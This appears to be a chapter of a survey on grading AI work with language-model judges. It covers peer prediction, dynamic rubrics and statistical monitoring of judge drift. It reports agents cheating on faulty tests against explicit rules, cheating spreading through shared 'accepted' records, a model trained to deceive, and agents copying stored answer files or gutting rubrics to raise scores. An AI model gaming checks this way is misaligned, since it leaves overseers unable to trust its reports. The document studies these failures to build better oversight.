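A model whose answer raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.4 earns log 2, or about 0.69. Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to give deceptive answers. Training on peer-prediction scores then restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Rewards from an ordinary 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well.

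This is promising for work too hard for the available judges, but the conditions were favorable. Four copies of one model supplied the answers for training, and only one was told to deceive. The theory covers deception by one model at a time, and Qiu and colleagues leave collusion as an open problem.

Models can also produce the same effect without colluding. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) assumes that the graders' reports are independent once the truth is fixed, because each grader runs separately. Running separately stops graders from copying one another, but they can still make the same mistakes. Kohli's nine judges ran separately, and their errors were still correlated. Peer prediction can reward a mistake that most graders share, because the mistake helps predict what the others will report.

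### What an acceptance label does to teammates

Agents can also learn from grades without any designed reward. Many agent teams keep a shared record of earlier submissions that labels each one as passed or failed. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) tested how such labels affect the agents who read them. The 17 preregistered experiments used six frontier models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. About 80% of that total ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

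Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade getting around the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it passed the faulty test by breaking this rule. An automatic check labeled work "accepted" if it passed the tests, so the record marked cheating as accepted and honest solutions as rejected.

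Among agents that saw an accepted cheat by a teammate, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect because it comes from live teams, where a problem that tempted one agent to cheat would tempt its teammates too, whatever the record contained. The effect was still very large when Vaid controlled the contents of the record. Among agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna, 96% cheated if they saw an accepted cheat and 44% if they didn't. For GPT-4.1 the figures were 86% and 9%, and for GPT-5.6 Terra they were 58% and 17%.

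Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. It was the only Anthropic model in the study, so the result can't show which part of its training was responsible.

Cheating fell only from 96% to 68% when a line in the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance. The same line showed that the teammate had been penalised, so some of the fall may reflect the threat of a penalty rather than the loss of approval.

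Early warnings worked better. When the record had no labels, a chat message from an honest teammate that named the faulty test and the rule cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. In another experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning when the cheat had no label, but 82% did when it was already marked as accepted in the record. A second warning also helped. With one cheater among six teammates and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two.

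Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more on new work, but mainly within the same conversation. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The models' weights never changed, so starting a new conversation largely removed the influence.

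Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. In each network, one cheater and 64 honest agents were planted, and every agent saw the unlabeled work of six neighbors. On one problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When the honest agents posted warnings, it rose only to 12%. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread seems to depend heavily on the task.

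### Whether a shared standard moved

Vaid interprets an accepted cheat as a sign of what the group tolerates. If that is right, the agents' shared idea of acceptable work changed, much as human graders' idea of good work changes under criteria drift. Agents that copied a cheat often cited its acceptance in their written reasoning. But a teammate's submission also shows how to pass, and an agent could copy the method without believing anyone had permitted it.

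Several experiments with GPT-5.6 Luna are relevant here. The statement in the table told agents that work passing the visible tests would be labeled accepted.

| What the agent saw | Agents who cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Only the statement about acceptance | 30 of 68 (44%) |
| A teammate's cheat, with no label or statement | 54 of 84 (64%) |
| The cheat with its label | 68 of 84 (81%) |
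| The cheat with the statement | 74 of 84 (88%) |
| The cheat with both | 81 of 84 (96%) |

The rows come from three experiments, so small differences between them mean little. Still, the statement increased cheating without describing a method, and an unlabeled cheat increased it without any approval from the check, so both explanations seem partly right. An unlabeled cheat doesn't test the effect of the method alone, though, because it also shows that a teammate was willing to break the rule.

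An agent can also take "accepted" to mean only that such work will pass. If it wants to pass, it could then submit similar work while still regarding it as forbidden. In one experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with none in a team of the same size with an empty record. Nobody had approved a cheat in that experiment, and the record showed only that honest work didn't pass.

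The experiment with an AI reviewer comes closest to measuring a grading standard. GPT-5.6 Luna read each submission and decided whether to accept it, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Other agents running on the same model then saw the cheats, nearly all labeled rejected, and 59 of 172 cheated anyway. When its job was to pass, the model often committed a violation it could evidently recognise when grading. The agents' conduct changed, but there was no sign that the grading standard had loosened.

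This doesn't rule out a change in grading, because Vaid did not compare reviewers who had seen accepted cheats with reviewers who hadn't. A direct test would show some agents an accepted cheat and others an empty record, then have both groups grade the same submissions and solve a new problem. If the exposed group passed more of the cheats, its grading standard would have changed. If it graded the same way but cheated more, the record would have changed only how it solved problems.

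In either case, a mistaken acceptance can do more damage in a shared record than in a private grade. Vaid recommends labeling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and giving any warnings before then. Rejected cheats may also need to be removed from the record, since agents copied those too, but nobody has tested whether removing them stops the cheating from spreading.

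## Trials of grading criteria that are revised as the work changes

The agents in Vaid's experiments learned to get around a test that every correct solution failed. A team that notices such a fault can correct the test, and it can also correct a rubric that has stopped working. People revised their criteria by hand in the EvalGen study, but some newer systems use dynamic rubrics, which software rewrites while a model is training. However, a score under the new criteria may not mean the same as a score under the old ones.

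### How a fixed rubric stops working

*EvoRubrics* (2026) describes how a fixed rubric can be too hard at the start of training and too easy at the end. At first the model's answers are so weak that a strict rubric gives them all low scores. Later most answers meet every criterion. In both cases the scores barely differ, so the training algorithm can't use them to pick out the better answers.

A rubric can also leave out something important. *DR Tulu* includes a deliberately simple experiment in which a small Qwen model was trained on a single task, writing a survey of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a technique in which a model looks up documents before it answers. The starting rubric required only that the survey mention the first paper to propose RAG, which can be done in one sentence. During training the model produced unwanted reasoning in code, and a judge applying this rubric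 had no reason to mark it down.

An agent can also learn to satisfy the wording of a criterion without doing better work. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an optimizer, a language model that rewrites an agent's prompt to raise its score. The optimizer found that the judge favored certain keywords and had the agent open every explanation with boilerplate full of them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent got no better at finding defects. Adding a criterion can fix an omission, but an agent that has exploited one wording may well exploit the revised wording too.

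Dynamic rubrics usually change the criteria and keep the judge frozen. Two methods from 2024 instead kept the written scale fixed and changed the judge with every round of training. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan and colleagues had a model grade its own answers and then trained it on the grades. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* added a step in which the model also graded its own grading. Ulurmak and Kurban expect models in this kind of loop to drift away from human judgement.

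### How DynamicRubric writes its criteria

In *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), researchers at Tsinghua University and Tencent train two models together. One answers questions, and the other, the generator, writes the criteria for grading those answers. Both start as copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. A third model, the verifier, stays fixed and grades the answers against the criteria.

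For each question, the answering model writes eight answers. The generator reads the question and the eight answers, which are in no particular order, and writes yes/no criteria with weights from 1 to 5. The verifier checks every answer against every criterion. An answer's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

The generator earns a reward for criteria that separate the answers. If a share p of the answers meets a criterion, that criterion scores p(1 − p), and the reward is the weighted average of these scores over the list. A criterion scores 0 if all eight answers meet it, about 0.11 if only one does, and the maximum of 0.25 if four do.

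This reward can't tell good answers from bad ones, since a criterion that only the four worst answers meet also earns 0.25. The researchers therefore add a second reward based on Nectar, a public collection with seven ranked answers to each question. The generator doesn't see the ranked answers. It writes its criteria from the eight new ones, and the verifier then applies those criteria to the ranked set. Each pair of ranked answers contributes

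log σ(S_i − S_j) / ((j − i) × 2^(i−1))

Here S_i is the score of the answer ranked i, and S_j is the score of an answer ranked below it. The function σ rises from 0 to 1 as S_i moves from far below S_j to far above it, so the generator does best when the better answer scores higher. The divisor gives the most weight to neighbouring answers near the top of the ranking.

The researchers then alternate between updating the generator on the answering model's current answers and updating the answering model on the updated generator's scores. The algorithm compares each score with the average for its group of eight, so only differences within the group matter.

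One published example is a multiple-choice question about the angular momentum of Hurricane Florence. The untrained generator's criteria were that an answer should follow the format, show its steps, use the right formula and stay on topic. Both answers met these criteria and tied at 15 points. The trained generator's criteria covered details such as the values used for mass and radius, and the preferred answer won by 53 points to 24. These criteria rewarded features of the better answer, but none of the eight that were published covered the other answer's real mistake, an implausibly high speed of rotation.

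Scores from different groups can't be compared because each group has its own criteria. The generator is rewarded most when half the answers meet a criterion, so the average score should stay near one half however good the answers become, and a dashboard of these scores would show little progress.

### Gains over fixed criteria

The researchers measured progress on four benchmarks of open-ended questions instead. The table shows how Qwen3-8B did after training with different sources of reward. The first number in each cell is the score from the main judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the second is from GPT-4.1, which regraded the same answers as a check. The reward models give each answer a single score without criteria. For the fixed rubrics, a model with 235 billion parameters wrote criteria for each question before seeing any answers.

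| Source of reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard 2.0 | WildBench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 38.5 / 22.7 | 9.0 / 3.6 | 16.4 / 38.4 | 57.8 / 64.4 |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 50.6 / 40.2 | 15.3 / 6.8 | 22.3 / 45.2 | 60.2 / 67.6 |
| Reward model, 70 billion parameters | 35.2 / 23.0 | 10.3 / 3.2 | 17.5 / 38.1 | 56.2 / 62.3 |
| Fixed rubrics | 58.5 / 54.1 | 15.7 / 10.5 | 25.2 / 47.6 | 61.6 / 69.2 |
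| DynamicRubric | 67.1 / 67.1 | 21.0 / 19.7 | 30.7 / 51.6 | 64.3 / 72.6 |

DynamicRubric came first on every benchmark with both judges. The judges gave very different scores, about 20 points apart on WildBench, but ranked the top three methods in the same order. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on one judge's quirks. It could still reflect a preference that both judges share, and no people graded the answers.

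The comparison with fixed rubrics doesn't isolate the effect of revising criteria as the answers change, because DynamicRubric's generator also saw the answers and was trained on ranked examples. A second round of training tests that effect more directly. The researchers continued training the answering model with either the old generator or one updated on the model's latest answers, and the updated generator produced larger gains on all four benchmarks. Keeping the criteria current therefore seems to help, at least over two rounds.

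The ranked answers helped the generator less than the reward for separating answers did. Across six tests of whether its criteria favor the preferred answer, the generator averaged 58.1% with both rewards, 56.9% without the ranked answers and 52.7% without the reward for separating answers. Its instructions already tell it to phrase criteria so that "yes" means good, so most of them probably favor better answers even without the ranked answers. The ranked answers might matter more over a longer run.

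The 70-billion-parameter reward model beat DynamicRubric's generator on three of four tests of judging ordinary pairs of answers, but training Qwen3-8B on the reward model's scores barely improved it and sometimes made it worse. A team choosing a judge for training should therefore test the judge on answers from the model that will be trained.

Tencent now uses a model trained this way for the AI answers in WeChat's search, which handles tens of millions of requests a day. In a live comparison with the previous model, people searched more, stayed longer and responded more positively. These are the only human reactions in the study, and Tencent withheld the figures. More searching could also mean that the answers left people unsatisfied.

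### What ties the new criteria to human judgement

DynamicRubric is linked to human judgment only indirectly. GPT-4 ranked the answers in Nectar, so the criteria are tied to that model's preferences. If GPT-4 favored longer answers, for instance, the generator could be rewarded for criteria that favor them too.

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) starts with criteria that people wrote. During training, a language model compares pairs of answers and adds criteria for errors or strengths that the list missed. This improved results by up to 8 percentage points over the human criteria alone. The benchmarks included GPQA, a set of science questions with known answers. Because none of the benchmarks used the added criteria, their results can be compared before and after a revision, even though the training scores cannot. The human criteria stay on the list, but people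 might not endorse the additions.

*Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) has the model write some answers with the rubric in view and some without it, and uses the difference to adjust the criteria. This shows what the model can do, which helps set the difficulty, but it can't show what people value. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) points out that human labels are a bottleneck too, because people have to supply them. Methods that constantly revise criteria are attractive partly because they need few new labels, but having few labels also leaves few chances to detect when the criteria have become wrong.

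Some systems revise their grading criteria even more often. In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a generator writes a new rubric at every turn of a supportive conversation, since a person who first needs comfort may later want advice. All the candidate replies at one turn share a rubric, so their scores can be compared with one another but not with scores from other turns.

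### A judge's faults become an agent's rules

Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) show in *Learning to GUIDE the Group* what a poor rubric can do to the agents that learn from it. They built an AI facilitator for text discussions among three people. It follows a playbook of written rules, which a language model revised over 30 rounds. In each round, a judge looked at sampled moments in real conversations and compared what the facilitator would do, including staying silent, under the new and old playbooks.

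The researchers' first rubric agreed with human annotators at a kappa of only 0.29. When they used it for learning, the playbook gained a rule that the facilitator must step in after every set number of turns, though no annotator had endorsed anything like it.

To improve the rubric, the researchers had 20 people judge 50 moments, with four votes on each. The disagreements suggested that people first consider how the discussion is going, then decide whether the facilitator should speak. So under the new rubric, the judge first assigns the conversation to one of six states, such as productive, confused or stalled, and quotes evidence for that choice. It then scores the timing against what that state calls for. Certain faults also cap the content score. For example, a message that misdescribes the discussion can get at most 2 out of 5.

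Kappa rose to 0.70, and the judge matched the panel on 80% of the moments. All ten mismatches were on moments where the four annotators had split evenly.

Liu and colleagues revised the rubric after studying agreements and disagreements with the annotators, and the 0.70 comes from the same 50 moments. These do not seem to have been a held-out test, so the figure for new conversations is probably lower. Wahi shows how large such a gap can be. A prompt for judging code, tuned on 15 folders, exactly matched the reference scores on 80% of them but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. On the other 39 folders, it matched about 16, or 41%. A model had assigned the reference scores for those 39, which may explain some of the drop.

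Liu and colleagues did test the facilitator itself independently, using the finished playbook in 462 live conversations with new participants. They compared these with 432 earlier conversations in which the facilitator had followed prompts written by experts. Reported friction fell from 1.60 to 1.42 on a five-point scale, and the facilitator used 29% fewer words. But the new participants rated its contribution to productivity 0.30 points lower, though they had also expected 0.21 points less beforehand. In the negotiation task, agreements that left some of the available money unallocated rose from 3 of 130 to 12 of 138. The increase could be chance, but the playbook had also dropped an explicit rule from the expert prompts about how to split the money.

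The judge scored each moment separately, so it could not account for the downside of a facilitator staying quiet throughout. The facilitator had learned to interrupt on a schedule under the first rubric, and it may have learned to hold back slightly too much under the second.

Liu and colleagues revised the rubric and then froze the judge, which makes all 30 rounds of learning comparable in principle. But each round compared only neighbouring versions, and a series of small wins doesn't measure total progress. They therefore also compared the final playbook with the expert prompts on 736 moments from unseen groups. The playbook won 61.4% of the time, counting ties as half a win.

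### Criteria drawn from subject knowledge

A judge can also write better criteria if it first recalls what an expert would check. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) tested this in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, suspecting that judges often agree only because they reward the same surface features, such as tidy formatting and a confident tone. They had Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 grade the answers of 32 models to 100 writing tasks at 11 temperatures, 105,600 gradings in all. The judges ranked the models almost identically, with an average correlation of 0.99, but their scores on individual answers correlated at only 0.72.

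One task was a pitch to investors for a tutoring company in China. Claude gave the pitch 9.3 out of 10 and Gemini gave it 9.9, though China had banned for-profit tutoring of this kind in 2021. The researchers then used a procedure called MERG, in which the judge writes down relevant knowledge, lists biases it might fall into, writes a rubric for the task and scores the answer with evidence. With MERG, Claude mentioned the ban and gave the pitch 6.5, and GPT-5.1 gave it 3.7. Gemini still gave it 9.9 and praised it for turning the policy to the company's advantage.

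MERG lowered overall agreement between judges, whose correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.43 on one model's answers and from 0.67 to 0.53 on another's. Song and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that the earlier agreement was shallow. As evidence that the drop wasn't just noise, they point out that agreement rose by 0.22 in education and 0.27 in academic writing, where professional standards exist, and fell by 0.06 in literature.

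Those figures are hard to reconcile with the overall drop. Finance and politics lay between the extremes, so agreement fell by no more than 0.06 in any of the five named subjects, yet it fell by 0.14 to 0.22 across all tasks. The judges may have come to disagree about which subjects had the better answers, which would lower the overall correlation without affecting the correlation within a subject. The study has no human grades. It shows that judges with more specific criteria catch some serious faults, as Claude did with the pitch, but not that their scores are more accurate in general.

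The researchers also measured how much agreement comes from sharing a rubric. When each judge wrote its own, the average correlation was only about 0.24. When the judges shared just the names of five criteria (content, style, structure, language and creativity), it rose to about 0.62. The increase is 62% of the higher figure, so Song and colleagues conclude that most agreement comes from the structure of the rubric. But if one judge grades a ghost story on atmosphere and another on plot, a low correlation between their scores doesn't mean that either is careless, because they are measuring different things.

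If every judge writes a new rubric each time, scores can't be compared across judges or dates. A team can avoid this by having one judge write each task's rubric once, then storing it and giving it to all the judges. Song and colleagues suggest storing the early steps to save money, since the full procedure uses three to four times as many tokens as ordinary grading, but doing so also keeps the standard fixed.

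### Rewriting a prompt for consistency

Software can also revise a judge's prompt solely to make its scores repeatable. In *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 grade records of agents at work on separate criteria, five times each. Scores for the quality of an agent's plan were the least consistent, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.628. The researchers then used OpenEvolve, a program that has a language model write many variants of a prompt, and kept the variant whose repeated scores varied least. That prompt had more detailed scoring rules, and alpha rose to 0.814.

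Low spread is a risky target because a judge can reach it by giving everything the same score. The rise in alpha suggests that the judge wasn't doing this, but it doesn't show that people would agree with its scores. With the old prompt, the judge matched human grades on 69.5% of the test records, using a three-point scale, but that figure doesn't apply to the new prompt.

Another result from Jia and colleagues shows why error detection and consistency both need checking. They used a different optimizer, GEPA, to help judges of coding agents find more known errors. The tool-use judge's detection rate rose from 55.5% to 84.7%, but its alpha was only 0.539, compared with 0.829 in their earlier consistency test. The judge seems to have become better at finding errors but less consistent at scoring them. OpenEvolve then brought alpha back up to 0.743. A team that revises a judge's prompt should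 measure both detection and consistency after every change. It should also count false alarms, because a judge that objects to everything will find every error.

### Agents that improve against a faulty judge

When an optimizer uses a judge's scores to decide what to change, a single grading error can cause lasting damage. Wahi lists 11 kinds of failure from months of running such loops on contract review, legal compliance and code assessment. In one case, a data error had reversed some human labels, so contracts without required tax clauses counted as compliant. When the agent correctly flagged the missing clauses, the judge marked it wrong, and the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt.

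In another case, the optimizer was supposed to improve the rubric of a judge that graded code, but it replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies became unreadable, and the scoring software silently recorded a 3 out of 5 for each one. Since a constant 3 was closer to the reference scores than the judge's usual 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the placeholder.

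Some agents also found stored files with the expected answers and copied them. They passed all 47 cases of a contract test, compared with 68.1% when they had no access to files. One badly written case exposed the copying, because passing it required reporting an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation, which no honest agent would do. Wahi now plants such cases so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

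Rewriting the rubric did little for the judge of code. The table shows its exact matches with the reference scores for 54 folders.

| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions | 24 |
| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks | 25 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 24 |
| 5 | Score limits for a second kind of leak | 23 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score instead of after | 28 |

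Wahi concludes that changing the order of the judge's output works where giving the judge advice fails. The mechanism is plausible, because a judge that gives its score first can only use its reasons to justify that score. But the gain over the original rubric was three folders, in a single run with models from one company. Liu and colleagues' two-stage rubric also suggests that new wording can help when it is based on a study of how people decide.

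### Checks that a judge can't overrule

Wahi's remedy is to run deterministic checks, which always give the same result for the same input, before a language model reviews any proposed change to a prompt. These checks confirm that the change is small, adds few examples, contains no instruction to open files or run commands, and leaves the prompt readable with the same output format. No model can overrule a rejection. Once a change passes the checks and the reviewer approves it, the system reruns the tests and cancels the change if the pass rate falls.

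In about 50 rounds, these safeguards blocked or reversed 13 changes. Six of them had passed both the software checks and the reviewer but then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%, so reading a change was evidently a poor way to predict its effect. The rerun can also mislead where a judge decides whether an answer passes, because a change that appeals to the judge will raise the pass rate even if the answers are no better, as the keyword boilerplate did.

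Wahi also keeps some cases hidden from the optimizer. On the largest test, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 visible cases and 10.5 points on 19 hidden ones. Wahi is most willing to defend this result, but the 10.5-point gain amounts to only two of the 19 cases.

A deterministic check always gives the same verdict on the same output, but that verdict can still be wrong. One of Wahi's rules passed an agent's quotation from a contract only if at least half of it overlapped with a reference passage, so the rule failed correct quotations that skipped standard phrases. Such rules work best for properties that software can check, like whether a program runs or a reply has the required format. A judge still has to decide whether an explanation makes sense.

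### Comparing scores across a revision

A team that revises its rubric can keep its scores comparable by storing the old rubric and the old answers. It then grades both sets of answers under both rubrics, using the same judge throughout. Suppose the pass rates come out like this:

| | March rubric | June rubric |
|---|---|---|
| March answers | 70% | 55% |
| June answers | 85% | 72% |

The dashboard would show a rise from 70% to 72%, although the work improved by 15 points under the old rubric and 17 under the new one. The rise looks small because the same work scores 13 to 15 points lower under the new rubric. This comparison is possible with a dynamic rubric only if the software saves each version. DynamicRubric's frozen verifier, for example, could apply old criteria to new answers, but criteria written to separate eight early answers may no longer separate later ones.

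Sometimes the work will look better in one column but not in the other. A team might decide in June that brevity matters more than completeness, and the June answers could then score worse under the old rubric and better under the new one. The people who own the standard then have to decide what they want from the work.

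## Trials of fixed reference answers for detecting and correcting drift

Comparing scores across a change of rubric only works if the judge stays the same, and a team that uses a hosted model as the judge can't be sure it hasn't changed. If scores fall, the cause may be the agent or the judge, and a team that guesses wrong may withdraw a good version of its agent or ship a bad one.

### Telling a worse agent from a stricter judge

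Human graders cause the same problem. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an agent that conducts video job interviews for the recruiting firm micro1. Between March and August 2026, three reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches. The raw scores rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month. But a stricter reviewer joined in May and scored roughly half of each later batch, giving scores 0.79 standard deviations below the first reviewer's on the same batches. After correcting for who scored each recording, Zhang and Esposito found that the agent's score rose by 0.53 standard deviations over the period. Support tickets about interviews, which didn't depend on the reviewers, fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems, so the improvement was probably real.

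The correction was possible because the first reviewer scored every batch and the second reviewer's grading overlapped with the first's. If both had become stricter at the same rate, the agent would have looked worse and no one could have told why from the scores. When a provider replaces a judge without announcing it, the old version stops grading when the new one starts, so there is no overlap to compare.

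An anchor set solves both problems if the current judge keeps regrading it. The agent can't alter the anchors, so if their scores change by more than chance would explain, the judge has changed. If the agent's scores fall while the anchor scores stay stable, the agent hasn't necessarily got worse, because its new tasks may be harder.

### Two monitors and a guard window

Li built this idea into a procedure that returns one of three verdicts: "none", "system" (the agent got worse) or "judge".

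One monitor tracks the quality of the agent's answers. A cheap judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scores every answer, and a strong judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores a random 30% of them. The software uses the strong judge's scores to correct the cheap judge's average. If the cheap judge averages 0.70 on all answers but scores 0.05 higher than the strong judge on the answers both graded, the corrected average is 0.65. The monitor tests each criterion separately for each topic, looking for a fall of more than 0.05 below the healthy level. When Li pooled the topics, the monitor never detected a mild decline in a single topic, because the other topics diluted it in the overall average.

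The other monitor follows the strong judge, using 200 anchors. After every fifth answer from the agent, the software picks an anchor at random and has the strong judge regrade it. With the judge's score y and the human label h both on a scale from 0 to 1, the rescaled gap is

g = (y − h + 1) / 2

A gap of 0.5 means the judge matches the human label, and a higher gap means it is more lenient. The baseline is the original judge's average gap over all the anchors. Only a move away from this baseline raises an alarm, so a judge that has always been harsher than people doesn't raise one.

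| Agent monitor | Anchor monitor | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | No alarm | None |
| No alarm | Alarm | Judge |
| Alarm | Alarm earlier, or within the guard window | Judge |
| Alarm | No alarm by the end of the guard window | System |

The guard window is a waiting period, counted in answers, that starts when the agent monitor raises an alarm. It is necessary because a judge that becomes stricter lowers the scores of the agent's new answers as well as those of the fixed reference answers. Evidence of a change then builds up in both monitors, and the agent monitor may reach its threshold first. The wait gives the anchor monitor time to reach its threshold too.

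### Evidence as gambling winnings

Li's anchor monitor measures evidence as the winnings of an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the judge has become more lenient. Each regraded anchor multiplies the gambler's money by

1 + λ × (g − baseline)

Here λ is the size of the bet, which may depend on earlier anchors but not on the current one. A second gambler bets that the judge has become harsher, using the same formula with a minus sign before λ. If the judge hasn't changed, g equals the baseline on average, so the multiplier averages 1 and no betting strategy makes money on average.

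The monitor raises an alarm when any gambler's money reaches twice the number of criteria divided by the permitted error rate. With one criterion and an error rate of 5%, the threshold is 2/0.05, or 40.

Suppose the baseline is 0.5, and the judge now gives 0.8 to anchors that people labelled 0.6. The rescaled gap is (0.8 − 0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.6. With a bet of 1, each anchor multiplies the gambler's money by 1.1. The gambler has about 37.4 after 38 anchors and 41.1 after 39, so the alarm goes off at the 39th. With one anchor for every five answers, the agent has produced about 195 answers by then.

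Real gaps vary from one anchor to the next, which delays the alarm. If the gaps alternated between 0.9 and 0.3, their average would still be 0.6, but the multipliers would alternate between 1.4 and 0.8. Each pair of anchors would then multiply the money by 1.12 instead of 1.21, and the alarm would come at the 61st anchor.

The size of the bet also affects how quickly the alarm is raised. When every gap is 0.6, a bet of 2 raises it at the 21st anchor. With the alternating gaps, the same bet multiplies the money by only 1.08 per pair, because a gambler who stakes more also loses more. Li's rule sets the bet by dividing the average distance from the baseline by the average squared distance. For the alternating gaps, that gives 0.1/0.1 = 1. For the steady gaps it gives 10, which the software would cut to 2, the largest bet that can never leave the gambler in debt.

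### Checking a 5% test again and again

When an ordinary statistical test uses a 5% significance level, the 5% chance of a false alarm applies to a single test on an amount of data chosen in advance. It no longer holds if a team repeats the test whenever a new anchor grade arrives and raises an alarm at the first significant result. As *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains, the amount of data collected then depends on the data themselves, and every further test is another chance of a false alarm.

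Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated studies comparing two groups that did not differ. Testing the accumulating data 100 times at the 5% level, without adjusting for repeated testing, gave at least one false positive in 37.6% of studies. With 100 independent tests, the rate would have been above 99%, but successive tests share most of their data. A method based on betting gave false positives in 2.2% of studies.

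Statisticians have known since at least the 1940s that checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data is a problem. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, write that Francis Anscombe called this "sampling to a foregone conclusion" in 1954. They also cite a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted doing it.

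A team can inspect the gambler's money as often as it likes. If the judge hasn't changed, the chance that the money ever reaches 40 units is at most 1 in 40. If the chance were 1 in 20, a gambler who stopped on reaching 40 would have at least 40 × 1/20, or 2 units, on average. That is double the starting amount, which is impossible in a fair game. Each of the two gamblers has at most a 2.5% chance of reaching 40, so the chance that either does is at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts.

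Patra and Jha point out that a method with this protection can't be more powerful than the best test designed for one fixed sample size, and in practice it is less powerful. A team that knows when its judge changed should therefore regrade all its anchors at once and compare the two versions, as in Sunkavalli's 20-essay monitor, and use the betting process for changes that nobody announces.

### Results on two real changes of judge

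Li tested the procedure on HelpSteer2, a collection of AI assistants' answers that people rated on five criteria, and on TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts rated on four. Each test stream had 1,200 answers, with a change after the first 300. Li simulated 60 streams for each condition. The permitted error rate was 10% for each monitor.

In one condition, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the strong judge, which raised the average score on a criterion by at most 0.072. The procedure returned "judge" in 60 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 50 of 60 on TL;DR, and "none" in the other ten. Detection was slow, with a median delay of about 500 answers on HelpSteer2, and it depended heavily on the supply of anchors. With 50 anchors and a regrading after every 20th answer, the procedure detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

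This condition couldn't show whether the procedure mistakes a changed judge for a worse agent, because the agent monitor detects only falling scores and the new judge was more lenient. Li therefore also gave the original judge a stricter prompt, which told it to choose the lower score whenever it was undecided between two. For each dataset, only the judge changed in 60 of the 120 runs, and the agent also got worse in the other 60. The table shows how many runs received the verdict "judge".

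| Guard window | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| 50 answers | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| 150 answers | 102 of 120 | 119 of 120 |
| 300 answers | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

All the other runs received "system". The stricter prompt lowered scores more on TL;DR, so the anchor monitor raised its alarm sooner there, after a median of 205 answers instead of 370. Li changed no settings between the datasets, so the second is a fair check of the results from the first.

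Li counts the verdict "judge" as correct even when the agent also got worse, which happened in 53 of the 110 correct runs on HelpSteer2. In those runs, a team that stopped at this verdict would have missed a real decline in the agent. After a "judge" verdict, a team should recalibrate the judge and then check the agent again.

Too few anchors can lead the procedure to attribute judge drift to the system. When the judge's scores were artificially lowered by 0.25, with the small anchor set and a guard window of 50, the procedure wrongly returned "system" in 98 of 120 runs on HelpSteer2 and 112 on TL;DR. The agent monitor detected the falling scores quickly, but the anchor monitor raised its alarm too late. A team that makes its agent monitor more sensitive therefore also needs to grade anchors more often.

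Li compared the betting process with two other methods that used the same anchor grades. The rolling test, which Li calls the industry default, repeats a 5% test on the most recent grades. Li calibrated Page–Hinkley, an older method for detecting changes, on 60 streams without drift. Each cell gives the figure for HelpSteer2 first, then the one for TL;DR.

| Method | False alarms without drift | New version detected | Stricter prompt detected |
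|---|---|---|---|
| Betting process | 3% / 3% | 97% / 83% | 97% / 100% |
| Rolling test | 75% / 67% | 73% / 83% | 73% / 83% |
| Page–Hinkley | 8% / 3% | 8% / 40% | 65% / 100% |

The detection rates leave out alarms raised before the change. The rolling test raised 16 such alarms in 60 runs on HelpSteer2. The betting process apparently raised two, which would explain why its detection rate for the new version is 97% here rather than 100%.

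When only the agent got worse, on one criterion for one topic, the procedure correctly returned "system" in 41 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 56 of 60 on TL;DR. It missed the decline in 17 runs on HelpSteer2 and 2 on TL;DR, and wrongly attributed the decline to the judge in 2 runs on each dataset. So it detected a changed judge more reliably than a worse agent.

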